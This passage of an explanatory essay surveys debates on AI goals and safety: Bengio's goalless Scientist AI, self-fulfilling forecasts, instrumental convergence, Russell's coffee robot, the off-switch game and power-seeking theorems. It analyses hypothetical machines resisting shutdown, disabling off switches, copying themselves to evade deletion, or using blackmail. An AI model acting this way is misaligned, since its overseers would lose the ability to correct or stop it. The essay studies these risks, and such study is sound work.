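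The people who rated the frames would be horrified, but they never saw a frame like that. The frozen network has to extend their ratings to situations far outside its training, and any mistake it makes is outer misalignment. The critic has to predict the network's scores for plans that nobody has tried, which can produce inner misalignment. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for unusually high scores, and some of these will be mistakes.

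One reader of the critique pointed out that the intrinsic cost would use the world model's description of events, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help, but people would then have to label descriptions that are hard to interpret, and those descriptions would keep changing as the model learned while the intrinsic cost stayed fixed. Another reader proposed slowing the model's learning so that people could keep up, perhaps so much that it changed little over any five-year period. Engineers could also penalise plans that are too unfamiliar. Both measures would probably make the machine safer, but they would limit its ability to invent, which is a large part of its appeal.

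In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the criticism to planners in general. An AI that founds a company or invents a new science must either search for actions that achieve its goals or imitate people who have done similar things, because it couldn't succeed by acting at random. He thinks language models mostly imitate, and that this explains why they are usually decent. But a powerful planner turns "it is good if this person is happy" into "make it as likely as possible that this person is happy", by force if necessary. In July 2026 he named AMI among the organisations trying to build general AI in this way.

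LeCun and Byrnes therefore rank the two technologies in opposite orders. LeCun trusts a system with an explicit objective because people can choose the objective and add limits, while Byrnes distrusts it because it will pursue whatever they wrote, including their mistakes. As one of Byrnes's readers pointed out, the difference between the technologies is shrinking because developers now train language models with more and more reinforcement learning.

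Byrnes objects mainly to leaving the problem of safe goals until later, though he doesn't think LeCun's design is hopeless. He argues that anyone proposing to engineer a new intelligent species should address its attitude to humans from the start. LeCun strongly supports open-source AI, so the method for building a capable machine could become public before anyone knew how to write a safe intrinsic cost.

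Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains use something like this design and people are often kind. But he says kindness might depend on growing up with a human body, among other people, at human speed, conditions that engineers could hardly reproduce for a machine.

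## Whether a useful system can do without goals

If nobody knows how to write a safe goal for a powerful machine, engineers could try leaving the goal out. They would build only a world model, ask it questions, and let people decide what to do with the answers. Hawkins thinks a world model has no desires, but he still plans to give his machines goals.

The idea has a long history that includes oracles, such as the one Armstrong considered, and tool AI, which works out options for a person to choose from, as a route planner does for a driver. Earlier work on oracles mostly looked for ways to contain a finished superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, instead wants to train a system so that it never acquires goals. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him describing "pure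 knowledge machines", which would be like a scientist who knows a great deal but has no self.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, each made up of statements about what causes what. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct.

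Let $D$ be the data, $T$ a theory and $\ell(T)$ the number of bits needed to write the theory down. The weight of each theory is

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T)$$

so short theories that make the data likely get the most weight. To answer a question, the inference machine averages over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Suppose two theories explain the trials of a new drug equally well, but one takes two more bits to state. The shorter theory gets 80% of the weight and the longer one 20%. If the shorter theory gives a 1% chance of serious side effects and the longer one 50%, the weighted average is about 11%, whereas a system that used only the best theory would answer 1%.

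Nobody can add up every possible theory, so neural networks have to approximate both formulas. The world model can also generate artificial examples to train the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on one page of code but playing well takes a large network, which can learn from games generated with those rules. The researchers expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities.

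Scientist AI would also treat human writing differently from a language model. If a thousand websites say that a tonic cures baldness, a model trained to continue text might write another advertisement. Scientist AI would record that the websites said so and treat whether the tonic works as a separate, unobserved fact. The sellers' wish to make money may explain the claims better than the tonic working would.

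Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but its only action would be to report a probability. By their definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An ordinary image classifier has no such preference, but would gain one if engineers gave one category twice as much weight as another.

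Several features of the design should keep the system from developing goals. Training uses a fixed set of data, so the system can't improve its score by changing the world. Each well-posed question has a single correct probability, so the system can't choose among correct answers based on their effects. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it would struggle to carry out a plan over many answers.

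### LawZero's safety argument

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the design. It had $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero has since published a non-technical overview of Scientist AI and research on whether language models can detect noise in their own internal activity. Engineers sometimes add such noise during training, so a model that detects it might be able to tell training from real use. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components of Scientist AI.

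Its most important publication so far is theoretical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if training never favours a predictor because of the effects its answers have. This condition, which they call consequence invariance, rules out rewarding the system for good outcomes and also subtler feedback, such as keeping whichever version made the most accurate forecasts after release.

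Suppose we group all the possible predictors by their training score. Some fraction of each group would be dangerous, meaning that they would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with a guardrail in place. Let $R$ be the largest such fraction before training, and $C$ the most that training can multiply it. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C R$$

If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

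The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that $R$ and $C$ are small. Harris argued that there are many more ways to build a misaligned mind than an aligned one. Bengio and colleagues draw a reassuring conclusion from a similar count, because a predictor can be harmlessly wrong in far more ways than it can make exactly the errors a harmful plan requires. In their example, a harmful plan would require a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be one in $10^{20000}$.

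But errors with a common cause aren't independent. A single motive can explain all 10,000 of a fraudster's lies. If a simple hidden goal can produce the whole pattern of errors, this figure may greatly underestimate how common predictors with that goal are. Bengio and colleagues don't rely on independence in the theorem, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute $R$ or $C$ directly. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores, which could refute the claim that $R$ is small but couldn't establish it.

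The argument therefore needs evidence about training, as Harris's did. The paper doesn't include a finished method for sorting claims from facts, and it leaves the experiments to future work. But it gives a good reason not to reward a predictor for what happens after it answers.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor can affect the world even if its only output is a number. Suppose a trusted AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%, so either forecast would be accurate once people had read it.

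A common scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. The average penalty is about 0.20 for the calm forecast and 0.06 for the alarming one, because the alarming forecast makes the outcome more certain. A predictor trained to score well on its published forecasts would therefore have an incentive to cause a bank run, even though nobody gave it a goal about banks.

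Scientist AI should not have this incentive, because its training doesn't score published forecasts. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also propose asking what would happen if the system's answer had no effect, for example if a computer deleted it before anyone read it. That works for the bank, but not for every question. If thousands of drivers read that a road is clear, the road may fill up, so a forecast that assumes nobody reads it would mislead them. If the imaginary situation contradicts what the system has learned, the probability may not even be defined, and any answer would fit.

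In the 2026 paper, the predictor instead estimates what would follow from publishing each possible answer. A separate program, called the scaffold, chooses among the accurate answers by a written rule, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the problem of several self-consistent forecasts from the predictor to the scaffold. This is an improvement, since people can check the rule. But choosing the less harmful forecast requires judging which outcomes are better, so the complete system has an evaluator again.

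### The people inside the model

A good model of people has to predict liars and thieves as well as honest people. A detective can predict a burglar's next break-in without wanting to steal, but language models can imitate the characters they predict, including goals the prompt doesn't mention. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to avoid this because it explains what people write instead of continuing it.

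In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised the subtler worry that a theory could explain the data well and also contain hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer. Ten extra bits would divide its initial weight by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and a real agenda would probably need many more. This reply seems right when the agenda is added to a theory that had none. It is less convincing if the shortest good explanation already includes a capable agent, since the agenda might then need few extra bits.

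The danger could also come from the network that approximates the formulas, even if the ideal answer is harmless. In the later design, the system can write out its reasoning in sentences and estimate each one's probability, so a hidden agent should either show up in the explanation or make the predictions worse. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could contain information that never appears in its explanations. They rely on the argument about rare patterns of error for such cases.

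### Whether hard thinking needs reward

Byrnes was once enthusiastic about building a tool that learned only by prediction, but he came to doubt that it could be very capable. In his account, ideas in the neocortex survive partly because they predict well and partly because they lead to reward. Without reward, the brain would have no way to choose among self-fulfilling predictions. "I will move my arm" comes true whenever the brain sends the prediction to the arm's muscles, so its accuracy doesn't show whether moving the arm was a good idea.

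Even a tool that doesn't move an arm has to choose what to think next. The prediction "When I face this kind of problem, I will break it into parts" also makes itself true. Byrnes thinks a system without reward could still give answers that come to mind immediately, as GPT-3, an early large language model, did. Harder questions call for strategies such as brainstorming and giving up on dead ends, and he doubts that a system could learn these from prediction alone.

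Scientist AI does this kind of thinking with a component called the Explainer. It proposes intermediate statements that might help answer a question, such as a sketch of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. The 2025 plan is to train this reasoning with a method that samples explanations in proportion to a reward. The reward is higher for short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer. So the design uses reward in the mathematical sense, but the reward is for improving an answer, not for any later effect on the world.

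So even if Byrnes is right that hard thinking needs an evaluator, a thinker may not need goals about the world. The distinction between having an evaluator and having such goals is harder to maintain when thinking involves action. A scientist may need to search a database, run a program or do an experiment, and a system that chose experiments for the information they provide might learn to tamper with the source of that information. Bengio and colleagues would allow tools only when they reduce the error on the current question, and would use a guardrail to reject dangerous experiments.

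It is still uncertain whether such a system could compete with one that learns from success at real tasks. When Bengio and colleagues proposed it, researchers had not tried the methods it needs at the scale of the leading models. Byrnes is sceptical but doesn't want to discourage people from trying.

### From answers to actions

Even if the design works, people may want more than answers. Byrnes expects them to want robots and a world without work. He doubts that countries and companies could agree to build only tools unless they had extremely strong proof that agents would cause a catastrophe. The writer Gwern Branwen made a similar economic argument in 2016, writing that a tool that has to wait for a person to approve each step is slower than an agent, and that an agent can also learn more by choosing its own data and experiments.

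Companies have mostly behaved as this argument predicts. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) mentions that the software company Salesforce aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio accepts that most leading laboratories are still pursuing agents, under pressure to make money quickly.

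Bengio answers that people could get many of the benefits without agents. For example, Scientist AI could suggest informative experiments for human scientists to run. It could also check the actions that other companies' agents propose, though he thinks it would have to be at least as capable as those agents. Checking agents is a sensible use for a trustworthy predictor, but it assumes that people will keep building them.

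Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent, much as Armstrong imagined connecting an oracle to an AI with a goal. A short program would query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a given goal, carry out that action, include the result in the next query, and repeat. The predictor would need no changes, and all its answers could be honest, but the whole system would pursue the goal, and a better predictor would make it more effective. Zhu notes that some newer models predict actions together with future observations, which makes the boundary between predicting and acting less clear.

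Bengio and colleagues are aware of this and would put a guardrail between the predictor and the user. The guardrail compares the risk of a specified harm if it releases an answer, $p_1$, with the risk if it withholds the answer, $p_0$. It withholds the answer when

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a limit that people choose. Many small increases can still add up. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and each of 1,000 successive answers raises the left-hand side by 0.01. The guardrail would release them all, but together they would multiply the odds of harm by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, turning a risk of one in a million into about 2%. The 2026 paper therefore requires a separate limit on the risk from the whole series.

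A guardrail also protects people only if the operator keeps it on. The safety theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, and Bengio and colleagues say that laws and security measures are needed as well. Even if Hawkins's claim about world models is entirely correct, a careless or malicious operator could still quickly make one dangerous.

### From agents to models, but not back

The theorem of Richens and colleagues helps explain why this step is so easy. It shows that a sufficiently general agent must contain a world model, and it bounds the model's error. The bound shrinks as the agent manages longer goals or succeeds more often. Besides full observation, the proof assumes that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities are fixed, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

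Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

The converse of the theorem does not hold. The model of that environment would be equally useful for reaching any of the 20 states, and nothing in it makes one of them the goal. A planner needs a goal as well as a model to choose actions. Once it has a goal, an accurate model lets it find a good course of action without further experience of the world. A world model therefore has no goal of its own, but it provides much of what is needed to pursue whatever goal someone supplies.

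Even the agents in the theorem don't need final goals of their own. Each receives a goal as an input, much as a taxi driver receives an address, and the theorem concerns how well the agent achieves it. The theorem can't show whether a capable AI would develop a lasting goal that nobody gave it.

Richens and colleagues hope that engineers will extract models from capable agents and use them to check plans for safety, but the bound on those models' error is loose for rare events. If an accident has a true probability of one in 10,000 and an agent achieves 101-step goals at 90% of the best possible success rate, the bound allows an error of about 0.15 percentage points, 15 times the true probability. Engineers could therefore learn almost nothing from a very competent agent's behaviour about the kind of rare disaster a guardrail most needs to predict.

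### What pretrained language models show

Pretrained language models are the closest thing to a real test of the goalless approach. Engineers train them to predict text and don't design a goal for them to pursue in the world. Bengio and colleagues do not count such a model as goal-directed. It will continue a ransom note as readily as a wedding speech, because its training rewards it for matching the text and not for what the text would achieve.

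This is good evidence for Hawkins's view. These models gained broad knowledge of the world from pretraining, without anything like hunger or fear. Their abilities also count against the general claim that a system must want something to learn a great deal.

But a ransom note has a purpose, and a model that continues it well has to write what a kidnapper would write. If a program feeds each predicted word back into the model, the model can write a whole letter that serves the kidnapper's goal. The model may be simulating a kidnapper rather than wanting money itself, but this hardly matters to the person who receives the letter. If a computer ran the model's output as commands, the simulated goal could lead to real damage.

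The simulated goal usually depends on the text that evoked it. Given a nurse's diary instead of the ransom note, the same model will write about looking after patients. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore come from prediction alone, but this does not show that the model has a lasting goal of its own. Scientist AI would avoid this particular route to goal-directed behaviour by returning probabilities instead of continuing the text.

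Language models began as pure predictors, but developers soon trained them to follow instructions and used reinforcement learning to favour answers that people preferred. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe how developers then built agents by adding memory, tools and software for more advanced reasoning. These systems got some of their goals from users' requests and some from training, which may also produce goals that nobody planned.

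Researchers now also use language models as world models, often to build better agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how an agent's digital surroundings will respond to its actions. The researchers tried both keeping this world model separate from the agent and combining the two in one system. The separate version preserves Hawkins's distinction between a model and its goals, but it is still meant to make an agent more capable.

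## Why capable agents may seek survival and resources whatever their goals

An AI that combines a world model with a goal may also pursue goals its builder didn't choose. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals. He called these tendencies drives and, as Bostrom quotes him, expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. Few people have an urge to fill out a tax return, but most do it because trouble with the tax authorities would interfere with other things they want.

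### From a goal to its means

The argument for instrumental convergence goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. It can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, still has the goal, and has more ability and resources.
3. It is intelligent enough to work this out.
4. It can secure some of these advantages at a cost that its own goal makes worth paying.
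5. Therefore it will try to secure them, even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving or getting rich.

Bostrom lists five things that many agents would pursue as a means to their goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He allows for exceptions to each. For example, a program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence of its own. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile if rivals already hold them or the agent lacks the technology to use them.

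This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. A machine's final goal could be almost anything, but very different goals can require much the same means, so we can predict some of what the machine will do without knowing its goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

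The orthogonality thesis limits how far different goals can lead to the same means. If almost any final goal is possible, a machine could have the goal of being switched off as soon as possible, and it would have no use for survival. The argument for convergence therefore depends on such exceptions being rare among the goals machines are likely to have, or on people having trouble choosing one of these exceptions.

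Bostrom also warns against relying on a machine's good behaviour when that behaviour is only a means to its goal. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because they supply its electricity. If it came to expect that it could calculate more digits without them, it would stop cooperating, even though its goal had not changed.

### Hawkins's two improbabilities

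Hawkins compares this argument to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice in *A Thousand Brains*. In the scenario he describes, people ask a machine to do something, then ask it to stop, and it treats the second request as an obstacle to the first. He thinks this threat requires two unlikely things to happen.

Hawkins questions the assumption that a machine would accept our first request and ignore later ones. He argues that designers have to go out of their way to give a machine motives, and asks why anyone would design one to behave like that. He also questions whether a machine could commandeer enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it, which he thinks would require control of most of the world's communications, production and transport. A machine might avoid needing that much control by using blackmail, for example if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons. But people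 already guard against one another in such cases, by requiring several people to launch a missile and by letting no single person or organisation control the whole internet.

Hawkins had made a similar point in 2020, when commenting on Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) at a Numenta research meeting. He found it hard to believe that a machine would keep pursuing an old objective after someone had given it a new one. He said he might pursue something aggressively himself, but if someone asked him to stop, he would say OK. His colleague Subutai Ahmad had the opposite worry, that a machine that obeyed any random person would be very dangerous.

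Byrnes replied on Numenta's forum that a machine will follow a new objective once its programmers have installed it, but it might prevent them from installing it because it still has the old one. He compared the machine to a novelist halfway through a masterpiece, who doesn't want to die before finishing the book and would be just as unwilling to have brain surgery that removed the desire to write.

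This seems to answer the point about ignoring later requests. Hawkins stops when someone asks him to because he cares about things besides the task, such as the person asking. A machine would need something in its evaluator that had the same effect, and designers would have to build or train it in.

His point about commandeering resources is stronger. A machine that would resist but can't is a nuisance but doesn't threaten humanity. However, a machine could avoid being switched off without meeting the standard he sets. A program that had copied itself to a computer its owners didn't know about would survive their attempt to delete it, even if it controlled no factories or railways. It would need far more power to endanger everyone, so the scale of the danger depends on what machines can do and how much people let them control.

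### The coffee robot

Russell's best-known example is a robot that fetches coffee. Say its evaluator gives 1 if coffee arrives and 0 if tea arrives, and counts nothing else. The robot's model predicts a 50% chance that its owner will come in and ask for tea instead. It also predicts that, if it hears the new order, it will fetch tea. Listening is therefore worth

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

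The robot could also switch off its microphone, but the time and effort would reduce the value of the outcome by $c$. It would then certainly bring coffee, for a net value of $1 - c$. It will switch off the microphone if $c$ is less than 0.5.

The robot avoids hearing the second order because it would obey that order if it heard it. Nobody designed it to accept one request and ignore the next. The same reasoning applies if the owner might press an off switch instead of asking for tea, so a machine can have a reason to stay on without any fear of death.

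If the chance of a new order is $q$ and the penalty for ceasing to listen is $c$, the robot stops listening when $c < q$. With $q = 0.05$ and $c = 0.1$, it keeps listening. The robot's obedience depends on how hard it is to disobey, because this evaluator gives no weight to the owner's second thoughts. The example doesn't show that every goal-seeking machine will resist its owner, but disobeying will often get easier as a machine becomes more capable.

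Subtracting a penalty for switching off the microphone would not reliably prevent it, because a large enough benefit would outweigh the penalty. The same is true of any rule that a planner simply weighs against benefits.

Another repair is to give the robot credit for obeying. If tea also scores 1 once the owner has asked for it, listening is worth 1 and the robot gains nothing by switching off the microphone. But the balance has to be exact. If tea on request scored 1.2, the robot would do better by getting its owner to ask for tea, perhaps by hiding the coffee. If it scored 0.9, listening would be worth 0.95, and the robot would again prefer to switch off the microphone, provided that doing so lowered its score by less than 0.05. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied repairs of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none that had all the properties they wanted.

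### LeCun and Russell

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct to make it dominate others. They wrote that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Russell, Bengio and several other researchers then argued with them online, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

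Russell described a small mathematical model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A "human" in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting coffee includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, even though the robot has no hatred, emotions or desire for power. Pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so $c = 0$ and any positive $q$ is enough.

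LeCun had five answers:

- Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
- Only someone unbelievably stupid would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
- People could add new terms to the objective when the machine did something unforeseen, as education and laws do for humans.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is far more intelligent.
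- A second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Zador added that attacking people is a risky way to get coffee, because they would retaliate. He argued that a robot powerful enough for retaliation not to matter could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

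Zador is right that resistance usually has some downside, and a weak robot would probably do better to risk being given a new order. His force field doesn't help LeCun's case, though, since a robot that builds one is still protecting itself in order to fetch coffee. LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. A means can't be worth more to an agent than the goal it serves, but it can be worth nearly as much. If the owner is almost certain to ask for tea instead, being unable to hear the request is worth almost as much to the robot as fetching the coffee.

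The more important disagreement was about whether competent people would leave out the safeguards. LeCun compared this to building cars without brakes. He also said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that clever engineers had therefore put the wrong objective into a system used by billions of people, which LeCun had said nobody would be stupid enough to do. LeCun could answer that the company noticed and changed the objective, as he expects people to do with future machines. But Facebook's software could not predict that its owners would change its objective, or stop them. The case shows that good engineers can choose a bad objective and then correct it if the system doesn't resist.

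Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. If failure meant human extinction, a 0.1% chance of failure would mean about eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, so the two sides could agree about the odds and still disagree about how much work to do. Bengio thought at the time that people could probably solve the problem, though he wasn't sure. He also worried that a greedy or careless person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

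### A robot that doesn't know what its owner wants

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. The robot would aim to give its owner what the owner wants, but it would be uncertain what that is. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that coffee is worth +1 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −1, perhaps because the owner is trying to sleep. Doing nothing is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | Owner wants coffee (60%) | Owner doesn't (40%) | Expected value |
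| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch coffee without asking | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The owner knows the answer and will stop the robot if it is about to make a mistake. The robot therefore gains by leaving the off switch alone, because the owner will press it only when coffee would be worse than nothing. If $u$ is the unknown value of an action, then

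$$E[\max(u, 0)] \ge \max(E[u], 0)$$

so letting a well-informed person decide is never worse, on average, than acting or shutting down without asking.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this situation in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their robot is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. It needs no separate rule against disabling its off switch, because its uncertainty gives it a reason not to.

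The result weakens when people make mistakes. Let $p$ be the robot's confidence that the owner wants coffee, and $r$ the chance that the owner makes the right decision in either case. Acting without asking is worth $2p - 1$, and letting the owner decide is worth

$$p\,r - (1-p)(1-r) = p + r - 1$$

When $p$ is above a half, the robot should defer only if $r > p$, that is, if the owner is more reliable than the robot is confident. At 60% confidence, it defers to an owner who is right more than 60% of the time. Once it has watched its owner long enough to be 95% confident, it will ignore them if they are right only 90% of the time.

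That may be for the best if the robot's confidence is justified. But the designers might have given it a mistaken theory of how people's behaviour reveals what they want. It could then become very confident of something false and disable the switch when its owner most needed it. Ryan Carey raised this kind of objection in 2018. A more dependable sort of corrigibility would make a machine accept correction even when it was sure the people correcting it were wrong, and uncertainty alone doesn't provide that.

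The approach also assumes that the robot's final goal is to give people what they want, and installing that goal is a large part of the original problem. Designers would have to address Ahmad's worry about random people giving orders. If the owner and a burglar both reach for the off switch, the robot needs a way to determine whose decision counts.

### A theorem about random rewards

A later review of the 2019 debate, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, says that "confusion hangs thick in the air". The debate lacked a way to say how many goals would make a machine resist being switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposed one.

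Suppose a machine can either let someone shut it down, which leaves it permanently off, or stay on and choose among three other end states. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each of the four end states a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is the best choice three times in four, even though nobody gave the machine a preference for being on. If staying on gave it a choice of 999 end states, the figure would be 99.9%.

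The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18. In this sense, Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour staying on. They show that the same kind of count works whenever the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

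They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that an agent can collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ measures how much it values later rewards, then

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and averages the rest across many possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a machine that is switched off has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw. A machine that can still choose the best of three end states has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

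Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost ends up on a single "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore the better strategy under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully, and that it always acts optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future. The count gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers prefer some to others. The researchers acknowledge these limits, and they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

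Real systems are trained and are rarely optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the original theorem to trained agents. They argued that an agent that learns one of the many goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But the paper also reports a warning from Turner, the theorem's lead author, that trained systems don't optimise reward. A theorem about the best policy for a given reward can't establish what a network trained on that reward will try to do.

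### Outcomes and choices

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also assumes that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, but reaches a much less alarming result. In a one-off decision between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one protects its life or adds to its wealth.

The small example shows how this fits with the theorem. Suppose staying on still leads to the library, the factory or the garden, but chance decides which. The machine must then compare the reward for "off" with the average of the other three. If the rewards come from a symmetrical distribution, such as one spread evenly between 0 and 1, "off" is the better choice half the time. The three-in-four figure came from the machine's ability to choose among the three later, not from their number.

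Gallow does find some biases. A random agent leans towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards acts that give it more choices later. When it has at least three options, it also leans towards acts that leave less to chance. This is because the value of an act with several possible outcomes is an average of their values, so it is less often the highest than the value of an act with one certain outcome. This last bias could even favour shutdown, since the results of keeping a novel and disruptive machine running may be much harder to predict than those of turning it off.

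Gallow's finding about keeping desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. That may be right, but a planner judges a change of goal by its current goal, as Gandhi judged the pill, so it will usually protect that goal even if rationality doesn't require it to.

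Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the theorem's method of counting. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the machine can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the outside world has three, random rewards put the best state in Dreamland about 97% of the time. The reasoning that most machines would avoid shutdown now implies that most would choose Dreamland. Either Dreamland is a very easy solution to the problem of power-seeking, or a sensible machine would treat the dreams as one state because they are so similar.

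The second possibility is surely more realistic, and it affects the original count too. If the machine values every dream equally, Dreamland counts as one option against three. If it also values the library, the factory and the garden equally, staying on counts as only one option as well. The count depends on which differences the machine cares about, and the theorem doesn't determine which ones those are.

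However, Dreamland is of little help with the goals people are most likely to give a powerful machine. If the machine's goal is to cure a disease or build a colony on Mars, neither counting sheep nor being off has any value to it. We can work out directly, without counting anything, that the machine will do more for such a goal if it keeps running, as with the coffee robot.

Thorstad also doubts that the count is evidence of how lucky we would be to get a safe machine. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Someone could list the opposite preference, along with preferences for blackmail and murder, but lengthening the list doesn't make him more likely to have become a criminal. Belrose and Pope made much the same objection to counting the goals that fit a machine's training. The objection succeeds against the count, but Thorstad also claims that a superintelligence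 with imperfect training would reliably conclude that eliminating itself is better than disempowering humanity. He has no theorem for that either, and a machine could understand that most people would agree with him without wanting to act on it.

### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power would help a machine, it doesn't follow that the machine will seek it. Gallow remarks that a billion dollars would help him to achieve his ends, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire because it would take too much of his time. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

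- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim is easy to accept. Thorstad objects to the step from the first to the second. Money would be useful to him, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim goes further still, and very few people who want money or influence also want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't usually destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

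These comparisons show that the argument needs a premise about what else the machine cares about. They are less reassuring about machines than about people, because a machine whose evaluator counted only coffee would have no scruples. Countries also restrain themselves partly because war is expensive and their rivals can fight back. A machine with much greater abilities might not face the same deterrents. Gallow objects that whether something deters an agent depends on what the agent wants, so nobody can assume that deterrents weaken as intelligence rises. That is true of boredom or guilt, but the chance of getting caught also depends on ability.

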